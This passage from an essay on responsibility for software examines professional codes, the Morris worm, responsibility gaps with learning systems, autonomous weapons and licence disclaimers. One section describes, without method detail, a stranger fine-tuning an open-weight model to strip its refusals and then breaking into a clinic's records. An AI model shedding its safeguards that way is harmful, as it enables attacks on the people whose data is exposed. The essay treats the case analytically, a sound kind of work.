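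Under Rule 3, people who knowingly use software share responsibility with its authors. In 2010, after several financial companies cut ties with WikiLeaks, its supporters downloaded software that flooded those companies' websites with traffic. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold these supporters responsible for the attack because they chose to install the software. Earlier programs of this kind usually ran on people's computers without their knowledge, and Rule 3 does not hold those owners responsible. Under Rule 1, the people who wrote the attack software remain responsible in both cases.

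### What the professional codes require

No organisation backs the Rules. Engineers' professional societies have codes that differ on what a member owes after finishing the work. Two examples from societies based in the United States are the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which is international, and the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE).

| | ACM | NSPE |
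|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Consider the effects on everyone a decision touches | Put the safety, health and welfare of the public first |
| Monitoring | Where future risks can't be reliably predicted, reassess them often during use or don't deploy | No general duty to watch finished work |
| Repairing harm | Undo or reduce unintended harm as far as possible | Acknowledge errors, with no general duty to repair |
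| If superiors ignore a danger | Report it, and consider whistleblowing | Notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority |

The ACM's code comes closer to the claim about authors, probably because software changes more after release than a bridge does after it's built. Under the code's monitoring clause, a company that sells a learning system whose risks it can't predict, and then never checks it again, is in violation even if no one gets hurt.

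The NSPE's code requires an engineer who is overruled to notify others when life or property is in danger, whereas the ACM's code says only that whistleblowing may be necessary and warns against doing it carelessly. Enforcement also differs. The ACM can expel a member, but nobody needs to be a member to write software. An American engineer who approves plans for public structures generally needs a state licence, and can lose it.

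### The argument in steps

Nissenbaum explains why authors escape blame, and The Rules and the codes set out what they owe. The following reconstruction gives the reasons why they owe it:

1. Authors choose a system's design.
2. They know the design better than anyone else.
3. They can foresee some of its effects.
4. They can often still change the system, or warn its users, after release.
5. Anyone who releases something that could seriously harm others owes them reasonable care to prevent the harm they can foresee, for as long as they can still do something about it.
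6. Therefore, authors are responsible for the foreseeable effects of their systems after release.

The first three premises roughly match the usual conditions for moral responsibility, which are causal contribution, knowledge and freedom. The fourth explains why the responsibility continues. "Responsible" in the conclusion means that authors must take care and explain themselves. They deserve blame only if they fell short of reasonable care. Without that qualification, the argument would imply that all kitchen knife makers deserve blame, since they can foresee that someone will eventually use a knife to hurt another person.

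### Do authors really choose?

Users also make choices, some of which no author intended. A hospital might take a CT tool designed for adults and use it on children. Grodzinsky and colleagues think that a user planning an unintended use should ask the creator about it first, and Rule 3 makes the hospital responsible if it doesn't ask. But some misuse is easy to predict. A vendor that sells the tool to a hospital with a children's ward can expect somebody to try it there, and could have the software refuse scans from patients under 18. The objection therefore excuses authors only for uses that were hard to predict.

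Kirsten Martin, who studies business ethics, argues in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2019) that when a firm designs an algorithm, it also designs who does what in the decision, including how large a part the user can play. If the design prevents users from taking responsibility for the decision, the designer becomes accountable for the ethical consequences. By her reasoning, a developer can't escape blame on the grounds that nobody can question the system, because the developer made it that way.

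Suppose one version of the CT tool reorders the queue without telling anyone, while another shows radiologists the new order and lets them change it. If a patient with a bleed waits four hours, the first version's author has a much weaker case for blaming the radiologists than the second's.

Martin's argument could lead designers to add an override button and declare the user responsible. But the radiologist with a quota might have such a button and no time to consider using it. Responsibility must therefore depend on what users can actually do in the conditions the author should expect. Otherwise the argument would help create moral crumple zones, in which users are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

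Another objection is that the people who write the code often don't choose much either. For *It's about Power* (2023), Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. Insecure employment and their organisations' incentives often kept even relatively powerful engineers from resolving those concerns. An engineer who might lose her visa along with her job is less free than an executive who can delay a release.

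This objection reduces what an employee owes, but not what the company owes. The employee can still report the problem, put her objection in writing and refuse to sign a test report she knows is false. If she does all this and the company releases the tool anyway, she has probably done enough. In most cases, then, "author" should refer first to the organisation and the people who run it. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) likewise addresses managers, financiers and policy makers as well as developers.

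### Do authors know best?

Authors usually know more than anyone else about a system's design, but less than the deployer about where it is used. The CT developer knows which scanners supplied the training images, while the hospital knows that it replaced its scanners last month, so neither can see the danger without the other's information.

Technology and Society gives the example of a robot that navigates a hospital on its own to deliver remote care. Its engineers have to test it properly. The hospital has to train the staff who operate it and check, before buying it, that it won't conflict with existing procedures. This division is sensible, but it works only if each side tells the other what it knows. The premise is therefore better limited to one kind of knowledge, and it gives authors a duty to share that knowledge. A vendor that withholds the list of scanners as a trade secret can't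 blame the hospital for not knowing what was on it.

Authors may also understand a learning system less well than a conventional program. This raises a separate question of whether anyone is responsible when the system behaves unexpectedly, but it doesn't affect authors' responsibility for the many failures they already know about, such as poor results on unfamiliar scanners.

### What an author can foresee

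It is unfair to blame authors for harm they could not reasonably have foreseen, but it is hard to decide how precisely they must have been able to foresee it.

*Opening the sources of accountability* discusses an American missile-warning system that mistook radar signals reflected from the rising Moon for a Soviet attack. Its author doesn't think we should rebuke the engineers, because such reflections were outside their model of the world. This seems generous. People who point a powerful radar at the sky could be expected to consider what else is up there, including the Moon, so the error was foreseeable even though the engineers didn't foresee it.

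The same essay asks whether we want to hold early programmers accountable for the millennium bug, which came from storing years as two digits. It would be harsh to blame someone who wrote a program in 1965 for a failure 35 years later, since few people expected their programs to last that long. But whoever maintained those programs in 1995 could foresee the failure. Authors can foresee more as time passes after release, and complaints and error reports speed this up. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 could say in June 1985 that it hadn't expected an overdose, but it couldn't fairly say so a year later. This is probably the best reason for extending responsibility beyond the day of release.

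This premise is hardest to maintain for general-purpose models, because they have no fixed use. A company that trains a large language model can't list everything people will do with it. Cooper and colleagues describe a gap between a pre-trained model's general aims and the specific ways others use it, and suggest that a creator who left the intended use unclear may be partly to blame.

Authors can foresee many harms without a list of every use. They need only predict that some clinics will use the model to summarise patients' notes, and that a summary that leaves out an allergy could kill someone. A developer that advertises how well its model answers medical questions has foreseen medical use, and should test for that use or tell people not to rely on the model for it. For truly obscure uses, the downstream company that builds the product is better placed to test and should bear more of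 the responsibility.

### When the author can no longer change the system

The fourth premise holds for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can alter it or switch it off in minutes. It may not hold for software inside a device with no internet connection, or for files that thousands of strangers have copied. Companies also go bankrupt and stop supporting old products.

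An author who can't fix a system can often still warn people about it, publish a repair for others to install, or stop selling new copies. When none of these is possible, authors usually know before release that they won't be able to recall the system, so they should test it more thoroughly than they would if they could correct mistakes later.

Weizenbaum wanted scientists to reject work with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. Downes finds this test weakly supported. It is far too broad as a prohibition, because publishing almost any new idea is irreversible and has effects that nobody fully foresees, and it would have ruled out publishing ELIZA. The test is much better as a reason to demand more evidence of safety before an irreversible release.

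### The internet worm of 1988

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the early internet. He apparently wanted to show how weak the network's security was, and didn't intend to damage anything. To avoid overloading a machine, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their machines always report that a copy was running, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven.

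The worm copied itself far too often. A machine it contacted 70 times would end up with about ten unnecessary copies, and computers at universities and military sites slowed down or crashed. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend arranged for an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. A jury convicted him under a federal computer crime law, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991.

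Morris chose the design and knew it better than anyone. He probably didn't foresee how fast the worm would spread, but he had built in a check to prevent too many copies, so he had foreseen the kind of harm that occurred and misjudged only its extent. He also couldn't reliably undo the release, and he could have tried the worm on a few isolated machines first. By these standards he was careless even in 1988, although his inexperience and his attempt to stop the worm count in his favour.

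### The volunteer and the weapon

Suppose a volunteer writes a library (a package of reusable code) for tracking moving objects in video and gives it away. Thousands of people use it to count birds, study traffic and edit films. Years later, she learns that an arms manufacturer has put it into a guided missile.

She could have foreseen this in a general way, since armies have obvious uses for software that tracks moving objects, but she could have done little to prevent it. The standard definition of open-source software doesn't allow licences that exclude particular fields of work. She could have chosen a different licence that bans use in weapons, but an arms manufacturer could have ignored it or written its own tracker. It seems wrong to blame her for the deaths the missile causes, because her contribution was small and replaceable, the software's ordinary uses are valuable, and the manufacturer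 and the army made the decisions that led to the killing.

She still has duties as an author. If she discovers that her code loses track of objects in bad light, she should say so publicly, because someone may be relying on it where that matters. If she no longer maintains the library, she should say that too. If the manufacturer's missile then hits a bus because nobody there read her warning or tested the code at dusk, the manufacturer is to blame.

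Her position would change if she agreed to a request from the manufacturer for help in following people who run for cover. She would then know exactly what the work was for, and her contribution would no longer be easy to replace. Whether she was to blame would depend on whether the weapon and its use were justified, which a theory of software responsibility can't settle.

### The laboratory and the stranger

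A laboratory trains a model to refuse requests for help with computer crime. It publishes the model as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that determine its behaviour and run it. A stranger retrains the model for a few days to remove the refusals, then uses it to break into a clinic's records.

The stranger is the main wrongdoer. But the laboratory can't plausibly call the retraining unforeseeable, because researchers have shown repeatedly since 2023 that a modest amount of it can strip such safeguards. The laboratory also knew it could never recall the files. Its obligations therefore fell mostly before release. It should have tested a version whose refusals it had deliberately removed, because that is the version a criminal would use. If that version made serious break-ins much easier than existing tools did, publishing the model was reckless. If it added little,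 the laboratory may have acted reasonably even though someone got hurt.

Open release has benefits that count in this judgement. Outsiders can examine the model for faults, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. It also matters where the dangerous ability came from. A stranger who supplies thousands of examples of malicious code teaches the model something new, and so takes on more of an author's role than one who only switches off its refusals.

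Under Rule 2, the laboratory's responsibility does not end when another person freely decides to commit a crime. Some would disagree, but the rule is plausible in similar cases outside computing. A chemist who leaves poison in an unlocked shed beside a school has done wrong even if a thief uses it. The chemist is less guilty than the thief but is still to blame for leaving the shed unlocked.

### Whom developers hold responsible

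Developers often put the main responsibility on users. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI, in fields including healthcare, vehicles and process industry, for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*. Five of the six worried that their systems might cause harm, and most could name something their organisation had done to prevent it. After that, they thought, users had to be careful, as when a doctor judges the system's suggestions critically.

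The same developers thought users would gain little from knowing how the systems worked. One said of factory staff that "they don't really know what happens inside the system", and didn't think they needed to know. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that it is odd to expect people to evaluate a system critically while telling them so little about it. Martin worries about this situation, in which the design leaves users unable to take on the responsibility the designer assigns them. Another developer wasn't sure how much trouble uncertain information would cause users, and admitted to not really having spoken to them.

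Larger studies give a more mixed picture. Orr and Davis interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia for *Attributions of Ethical Responsibility by Artificial Intelligence Practitioners* (2020). The practitioners accepted some responsibility and assigned the rest to the powerful bodies that set the terms of their work, to users, and to the AI systems, which they saw as developing beyond their control. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many didn't think the questions in ethical guidelines were theirs to answer, because they built only one component of a larger product, an example of what Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands.

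None of these samples can show what most developers believe, and people who agree to an interview about responsibility may care about it more than their colleagues do. Developers' opinions also don't determine who is responsible. But the interviews do weaken the premise that authors can foresee some effects, at least as a description of what happens in practice. Vakkuri and colleagues found that developers thought mainly of physical harm and often ignored wider social effects. An author who never asks how people will use a system will foresee much less than he could have.

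Codes of ethics may not change this much. McNamara and colleagues (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers short ethical dilemmas. Telling them to consider the ACM's code made no observable difference to their decisions. Vakkuri and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the code has had little effect on how developers work, which goes somewhat beyond what an experiment with written dilemmas can show.

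Vakkuri and colleagues are more hopeful about regulation, which they say forces developers to consider ethical issues and raises their awareness of them. The interview behind that conclusion only partly supports it. The developer of a medical system said that strict rules made certain precautions a given, but that the team thought about ethics even less as a result because the requirements were already so clear.

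## Whether learning systems leave no one responsible

The case for holding authors responsible depends on what they could foresee. A system that keeps learning after release may do things that even its builders didn't predict. Some philosophers conclude that no one is responsible for the resulting harm. Others think that people remain responsible or can take on responsibility, and a few think that having no one to blame is sometimes an advantage.

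### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, gave the problem its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with ordinary objects. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. An instruction manual, or common knowledge in the case of candles, tells users what the thing will do and so gives them control over it. Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. In outline, the argument is:

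1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. A learning machine changes its own behaviour while people are using it.
3. Its maker therefore cannot predict or control some of its particular acts, and its operator often cannot supervise it closely enough to stop them.
4. Nobody else has that control either.
5. Therefore, no one is responsible for those acts.

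Matthias gives the example of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but it cannot prove what a lift will do on a given morning. Some mistakes are unavoidable because the lifts learn by trial and error.

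Matthias doesn't think human checking can always solve the problem. He describes a program for rural areas with no senior pathologist, which looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its makers tuned it to avoid missing cancers, so it sometimes classifies healthy people as ill. A pathologist could confirm each diagnosis, but a clinic with a pathologist wouldn't need the program.

He thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so its moral practice and laws have to deal with the responsibility gap. In *From coder to creator* (2009) he proposed criteria for giving machines a purely legal kind of responsibility. By 2023 his emphasis had shifted from unpredictable machines towards power. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

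### Predicting the act and predicting the risk

The third premise is plausible for particular acts, but authors can be responsible for releasing a machine that they know will sometimes go wrong. Matthias partly concedes this in his footnotes, where he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He also accepts that the manufacturer can predict the lifts' performance statistically, but dismisses such predictions because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors.

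A lift manufacturer and the developers of the skin-cancer detector can both be responsible for an error rate they knew about, even if they couldn't guarantee against individual errors. The responsibility gap is therefore smaller than Matthias suggests, covering harms whose kind or frequency nobody could reasonably have expected, even after careful testing and monitoring.

He imagines a version of Sony's toy robot dog, AIBO, that learns to save battery power by galloping and then gallops into a child. Nobody programmed the gallop, but a company that lets a robot experiment with its walk in family homes can expect collisions and could limit the robot's speed.

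The same is true of the CT tool. Suppose it learns from radiologists' corrections, and an overworked team at one hospital habitually dismisses faint bleeds. The tool starts to give such bleeds low scores, and a patient is harmed as a result. The developer couldn't have known about that team, but it could have foreseen that some users would make bad corrections, and it could have tested each change before letting it take effect.

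### Autonomous weapons

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army about the aircraft's limits, and its choices go beyond their instructions. The officer who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, whereas Matthias thought society had to live with its learning machines.

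Defenders of these weapons can reply that officers already answer for weapons, such as artillery, that sometimes hit the wrong people. An officer who knows that a drone mistakes civilians for soldiers in one attack out of 50, and sends it over a crowded market, has done something seriously wrong. Sparrow could answer that the officer is responsible for taking the risk but not for the killing itself. That distinction matters less than it seems, since such a killing was the risk she took. If nobody can estimate how often the drone makes mistakes, sending it is reckless too. Sparrow's argument is strongest against such weapons, which nobody should use without a way to detect their errors.

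Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, discusses a harder case, based on the experience of Paul Scharre, a former soldier. Scharre's sniper team was watching Taliban fighters in Afghanistan when a small girl, sent by the fighters as a scout, spotted the team and radioed its position. Scharre says the laws of war would have allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody suggested it. A drone built only to obey those laws might have fired. Its error rate would not reveal the problem, because shooting her would not count as an error under the standard it was built to meet. But people chose that standard, and anyone who has fought a war could tell them that soldiers sometimes hold back when the law would let them shoot.

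Some philosophers would blame the machine. Thomas Hellström has suggested that a system trained by rewards and penalties might be sensitive to something like praise and blame. Goetze replies that retraining a program is closer to retraining a dangerous dog than to holding someone responsible. Blame is partly an attempt to make wrongdoers see the reasons they ignored, and on this view current systems have no moral understanding to appeal to. If a future system had it, the fourth premise would need to be reconsidered.

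### Deciding in advance who will answer

Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that learning machines do not make a responsibility gap inevitable. People decide how a system learns, which tasks to give it and who will answer for the results, so if nobody answers for a system, it is because they chose badly.

The best objection is that this helps only with future accidents. If a system has already hurt someone and nobody had agreed on who would answer for it, saying that they should have agreed is not much use. But it may be possible to say who should have arranged an agreement. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this second-order responsibility, meaning responsibility for the fact that no one is responsible. If a conference reviewer ignores an assigned paper, the reviewer is responsible for the missing review. If the committee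 chair never assigned the paper, the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible.

Jiang and Naumov call someone responsible for a bad outcome if that person had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did later. Suppose several people each make one decision in turn, knowing what came before, and together break a rule they could have kept. Jiang and Naumov show that someone is then always responsible at some level, perhaps a chair who failed to assign a reviewer, or an official who failed to appoint a chair. So if the imaginary hospital had no safety officer, we would look next at whoever started using the tool without appointing one. The proof assumes that everyone knows where each combination of decisions leads, and Matthias denies that this is true of learning machines. The proof therefore supports Johnson on badly organised institutions more than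 on unpredictable software.

Writing about automated warfare, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) propose that a "person of sufficiently high standing" could volunteer in advance to take responsibility for what a machine does, according to Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*. Some makers of self-driving cars have similarly promised to take responsibility for accidents.

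But accepting blame does not make a person blameworthy. A mother who confesses to her son's burglary may go to prison for it, but he is still the burglar. A company could pay someone to take the blame while its executives carry on unchanged. The proposal works better as a way to create duties. A general who has publicly agreed to answer for a drone must explain its mistakes, and has a strong reason to ask awkward questions before it flies. She also needs the power to ground it. If nobody who understands a system is willing to answer for it, that is a good reason not to run it.

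### Answering without being at fault

Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that computing professionals must still take responsibility for it. When a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner, the parents haven't done it themselves, but they should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

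Goetze calls the parents' relation to the child's behaviour "moral entanglement". It arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and something else's behaviour begins. Goetze also uses Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to comfort the driver, but it would disturb us if he felt no worse than a passer-by.

Developers become entangled with a learning system by choosing its training data, deciding what to reward and judging when it has learned enough. Their profession also puts them in a good position to anticipate harm and correct it. When the system hurts someone, they owe some of what a guilty person would owe, such as an apology, an explanation, or changes to prevent it from happening again. They can also take some credit for the good the system does, as the owner of a heroic dog can. Goetze thinks the people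 who authorise and deploy a system are entangled with it too.

This fits many people's sense that a developer who is indifferent to an unforeseeable death has done something wrong. It also avoids a problem with The Rules, which hold authors responsible only for foreseeable effects and don't address the rest.

The weakest part of the theory is how it measures entanglement. Goetze says the duty is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity. By that measure, an engineer who thinks of herself mainly as a cellist would owe a victim less than a colleague who thinks of himself mainly as an engineer. It seems fairer to base the duty on how much each of them contributed and what each can do to help. For example, an engineer who has left the company can explain a design decision, but only the company can withdraw the product.

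Taking responsibility could also become too easy. A company that apologises sincerely after every accident and changes nothing deserves blame, and entanglement shouldn't replace that blame. Goetze's account is best kept for cases where people were careful. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes that people take responsibility together for medical AI whose workings nobody can inspect. This suits the hospital, where the developer can explain the model and the radiologist can explain the diagnosis.

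### Four gaps

People who argue about "the" responsibility gap may be talking about different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The hospital examples and remedies here are invented:

| Gap | What is missing | In the hospital | What might help |
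|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who fairly deserves blame | Everyone took care, and the tool still failed in a new way | Compensation, and an apology from the developer |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own conduct to others | The radiologist can't say why she trusted the score | Training, and a record of her own first impression |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | A public hospital can't say why it chose the tool | Published tests, and a regulator who asks questions |
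| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and can carry them out | Nobody thinks that watching for drift is their job | A named safety officer |

Matthias was mainly concerned with the gap in culpability. The other three gaps can appear with software that never learns, and they are often easier to close. A hospital could close all three and still have an accident for which nobody deserves blame.

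Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control", rather than using a separate tool for each gap. They distrust purely technical or legal fixes. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control in 2018. Under *tracking*, the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in its situation. Under *tracing*, it must be possible to connect what the system does to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand what the system can do, its likely effects, and that other people may rightly hold them responsible for it.

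Tracing is the familiar idea that responsibility for an outcome can rest on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have no control over his car when he hits someone, but we blame him because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a person can be responsible for a learning system without predicting each output, provided they understood what they were releasing.

The hospital could fail this test even though it has plenty of staff. Suppose the radiologist knows that she answers for her reports but doesn't know that the tool struggles with the new scanners. The developer knows about the scanners but thinks hospitals are fully responsible for the tool once they buy it. Tracing requires both knowledge of the tool's limits and awareness of one's own responsibility, and each of them has only one. The hospital could pass if the developer told the radiologist about the scanners, or if the contract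 made clear that the developer still has duties.

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) objects that keeping humans in control of a machine's operations risks losing the benefits of automation. That worry is fair if someone must approve every step, but tracing requires understanding rather than constant intervention.

How far back to trace blame is a harder question. Suppose the developer never thought about scanners. As Goetze explains, Michael Zimmerman holds that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance came from an earlier act that they knew was wrong. George Sher thinks they can be to blame even if they never realised they were doing wrong, provided the ignorance came from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make them who they are. Zimmerman's view would excuse the developer if he never thought to check, which is too lenient for professionals,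 because their training is supposed to make them think of such things.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility takes several forms and that our practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology. If nobody deserves blame for a missed bleed, the family can still demand an explanation and changes to the tool. The obvious objection is that explaining the harm doesn't make anyone culpable for it, so the gap in culpability remains. Flexible practices can also adapt unfairly, as when the public blames a pilot for a failure that began with the aircraft's designers.

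Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp also deny that there are gaps, but for a different reason. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, they argue that some harms are blameless and that blame for the others falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. An example from Matthias supports their view. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Few people would say that this leaves a gap in morality. A gap exists only if blame is appropriate but nobody is an appropriate target for it.

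Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is machines that are riskier than is morally acceptable. They seem right about blame. But a product that injures thousands of people through no one's fault differs from a sandstorm, because a company chose to sell it and profits from it. The injured people can reasonably expect the company to explain itself, even if it took every precaution. Veluwenkamp has since argued, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective. He would replace it with two narrower concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

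Calderonio defends human responsibility by asking whether a machine would do anything if nobody pressed its start button. He imagines an automatic car factory where the robots find that a part is missing and build a makeshift replacement. He thinks the robots haven't decided anything, because people gave them the ability to adapt from the beginning. Even if that's true, it doesn't show that the person who pressed the button is to blame for a bad car, and Calderonio admits that holding that person fully responsible may be too much. The people who let the robots improvise parts without requiring anyone to inspect the parts are better candidates for blame.

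### Whether some gaps are welcome

John Danaher argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a responsibility gap can be a relief. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Whoever chooses between them may feel guilty for years, even though either choice was defensible. If a machine chooses, no doctor has to bear that guilt.

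The burden is real, but somebody has to decide which factors count in a patient's favour. If the machine ranks younger patients higher, people made that choice, and the machine only makes them harder to identify. The family of the patient who died also loses a person who could explain the decision. Danaher's argument is strongest when the options are equally bad and the public has agreed on the rule beforehand, but then a lottery would spare the doctor the burden just as well, without a learning system.

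Peter Königs is optimistic more generally, and in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* he challenges pessimists to explain what is so bad about a gap. One practical answer is that companies that expect no blame have less reason to be careful, and victims may get no explanation. Another is that the word "gap" already implies that something is missing that ought to be there, so a gap that troubles nobody makes no sense. This second answer is weaker because it is mostly a point about language.

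### A vote among three people

Groups can produce outcomes for which no member is responsible, even without learning machines. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, proved that ruling this out has significant drawbacks. They count a person as responsible for some feature of an outcome if the person's choice helped to cause it (by the NESS test) and another choice would have been less likely to cause it.

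A *void* is a feature for which nobody is responsible. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each guesses between two equally likely places, and they miss each other because they choose differently. Each is responsible for going where they went, but neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither could have made it less likely by choosing differently.

Responsibility is *fragmented* when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees use a hiring committee as their example, and a hospital committee choosing a CT tool could be in the same position. Tools A and B keep learning after installation, while C does not. Only B shows its reasons. The chair votes for A, a radiologist for B and a manager for C, and the chair's casting vote selects A. The radiologist is responsible for the hospital having a tool that keeps learning,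 since she could have voted for C, but not for the hidden reasons. The manager is responsible for the hidden reasons but not for the learning, and only the chair is responsible for both.

The theorem concerns decisions with at least three possible outcomes. If a procedure rules out both voids and fragmentation, one person can force any outcome, whatever the others do. Braham and van Hees call this person a dictator.

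In outline, the proof is that without voids or fragmentation, anyone responsible for one feature of the outcome is responsible for all of them. A woman who did everything she could to get tool B chosen isn't responsible for its rejection, so if tool A wins, she isn't responsible for anything. All the responsibility must then fall on people who did not do everything they could for any other tool. Braham and van Hees show that this can hold for every possible vote only if ever smaller groups, down to a single person, can force the outcome they want.

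The theorem is about guarantees, so a particular vote can still avoid both problems without a dictator. Suppose three safety officers review the tool each month. The hospital suspends it if anyone votes to suspend it, restricts it if nobody does but someone votes to restrict it, and lets it run freely only if all three vote for that. If they all vote to let it run, each certain that the others will too, each is responsible for every feature of that decision. But if one of them votes to suspend it instead, that officer is responsible for everything about the suspension, and the other two are responsible only for the hospital not choosing the restriction.

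Braham and van Hees reject dictatorship because it concentrates power and wastes what other people know. They also reject institutions with responsibility voids, which would let culpable managers escape responsibility after disasters like the Bhopal gas leak. They accept the remaining option, fragmentation, but admit that it makes responsibility harder to see and sometimes unfair.

A safety officer who can suspend the CT tool can't force the hospital to buy a better one or hire more radiologists, so naming her as the overseer doesn't make her a dictator. She is responsible for some features of what happens and other people are responsible for the rest, which is another reason to put the limits of her duty in writing. The hospital would have to let her decide everything about the tool to guarantee that she alone would always be responsible for everything about it, and this is not an argument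 for giving one person that control.

The theorem is less informative about learning machines because it assumes that people know the situation they are in. It also covers only individuals. Some philosophers would hold the hospital itself responsible when none of its members is, which might fill some of the responsibility voids.

### Whom the public blames

Several experiments have tested whether people blame machines. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two, each with 200 participants and bail cases adapted from real ones in Florida. An AI system or a person advised on bail in one experiment and made the decision in the other. Participants then judged the system or person on eight kinds of responsibility, including whether it deserved blame, should compensate victims or had a duty to protect the defendant's rights.

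Participants blamed the AI systems about as much as the humans, and considered both equally liable and equally a cause of the result. They also expected both to justify their decisions. But they gave the humans more responsibility for carrying out and overseeing the task.

Lima and colleagues also describe earlier work with robots. Furlough and colleagues found that people blamed robots and humans about equally when the robot was autonomous and the main cause of the harm. Malle and colleagues found that people blamed a robot more than a human for failing to take the utilitarian option, the one with the best overall result.

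In a 2022 paper, Lima and colleagues warned that software that explains its decisions might attract more blame, because it would seem to have reasons of its own. Developers could then use it as a scapegoat. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha tested part of this in three studies with 1,153 participants, reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). The system's ability to explain itself made no difference to how much people blamed it, its developers or its users. People blamed designers and users more when the system seemed unfair or harmful, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system. Their blame of the system depended instead on whether they thought it was appropriate to blame a machine at all.

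These results help predict what will happen after an accident. They also lend some support to Nissenbaum's view that computers make convenient scapegoats. But they can't show who is responsible, because that depends on who is a fitting target of blame, and people can blame the wrong target. Lima and colleagues cite research which found that people look for an intentional agent to hold responsible and, if they can't find one, start to see intentions in other things. Short written scenarios also leave out much of what people need to judge fairly, such as whether the developer tested the system properly.

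Someone who thinks that responsibility is a social practice, with no facts behind it, might give public opinion more weight. But people who take part in that practice revise their judgments of blame when they learn more. They usually stop blaming a driver when they learn that his brakes failed without warning, and start asking about the garage. A participant who blamed the bail software might likewise stop blaming it on learning that its maker had skipped the tests.

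## When authors must pay for harm

A judge can order a company to pay for an injured person's treatment and lost earnings even if nobody at the company deserves blame, so courts rarely need to decide whether a learning system has left a gap in moral responsibility. The judge will ask whether the company skipped a precaution it had a duty to take, whether its product was defective, and whether the injured person gave up the right to sue.

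### What a licence can disclaim

Open-source software usually comes with a notice that its authors accept no liability. The MIT Licence, one of the most common, provides the software "as is" and disclaims the liability of "authors or copyright holders" for any claim or damages, in contract, tort or otherwise.

Such a notice can generally bind only the people who accept it. Suppose the vendor of the imaginary hospital's CT tool built it with a volunteer's free image-reading library, and a bug in the library blanks out the part of a scan that shows a bleed. The vendor accepted the licence when it copied the code, so it would probably lose if it sued the volunteer. The patient never accepted the licence, so the disclaimer doesn't stop her from suing either of them. She would still have to show that the volunteer owed her a duty of care, and a court might well decide that someone who gives code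 away doesn't owe that duty to everyone the code eventually affects.

A disclaimer may fail even against someone who accepted it. Under British law, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Germany has a similar rule for standard terms, and nobody there can exclude liability for deliberate harm in advance. American courts are more willing to enforce disclaimers, especially between businesses.

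The disclaimer seems fair between the volunteer and the vendor, because the vendor paid nothing for the library, could have tested it, and makes money from the result. The same disclaimer is much harder to defend when a large company attaches it to a product it sells.

### Negligence and the price of monitoring

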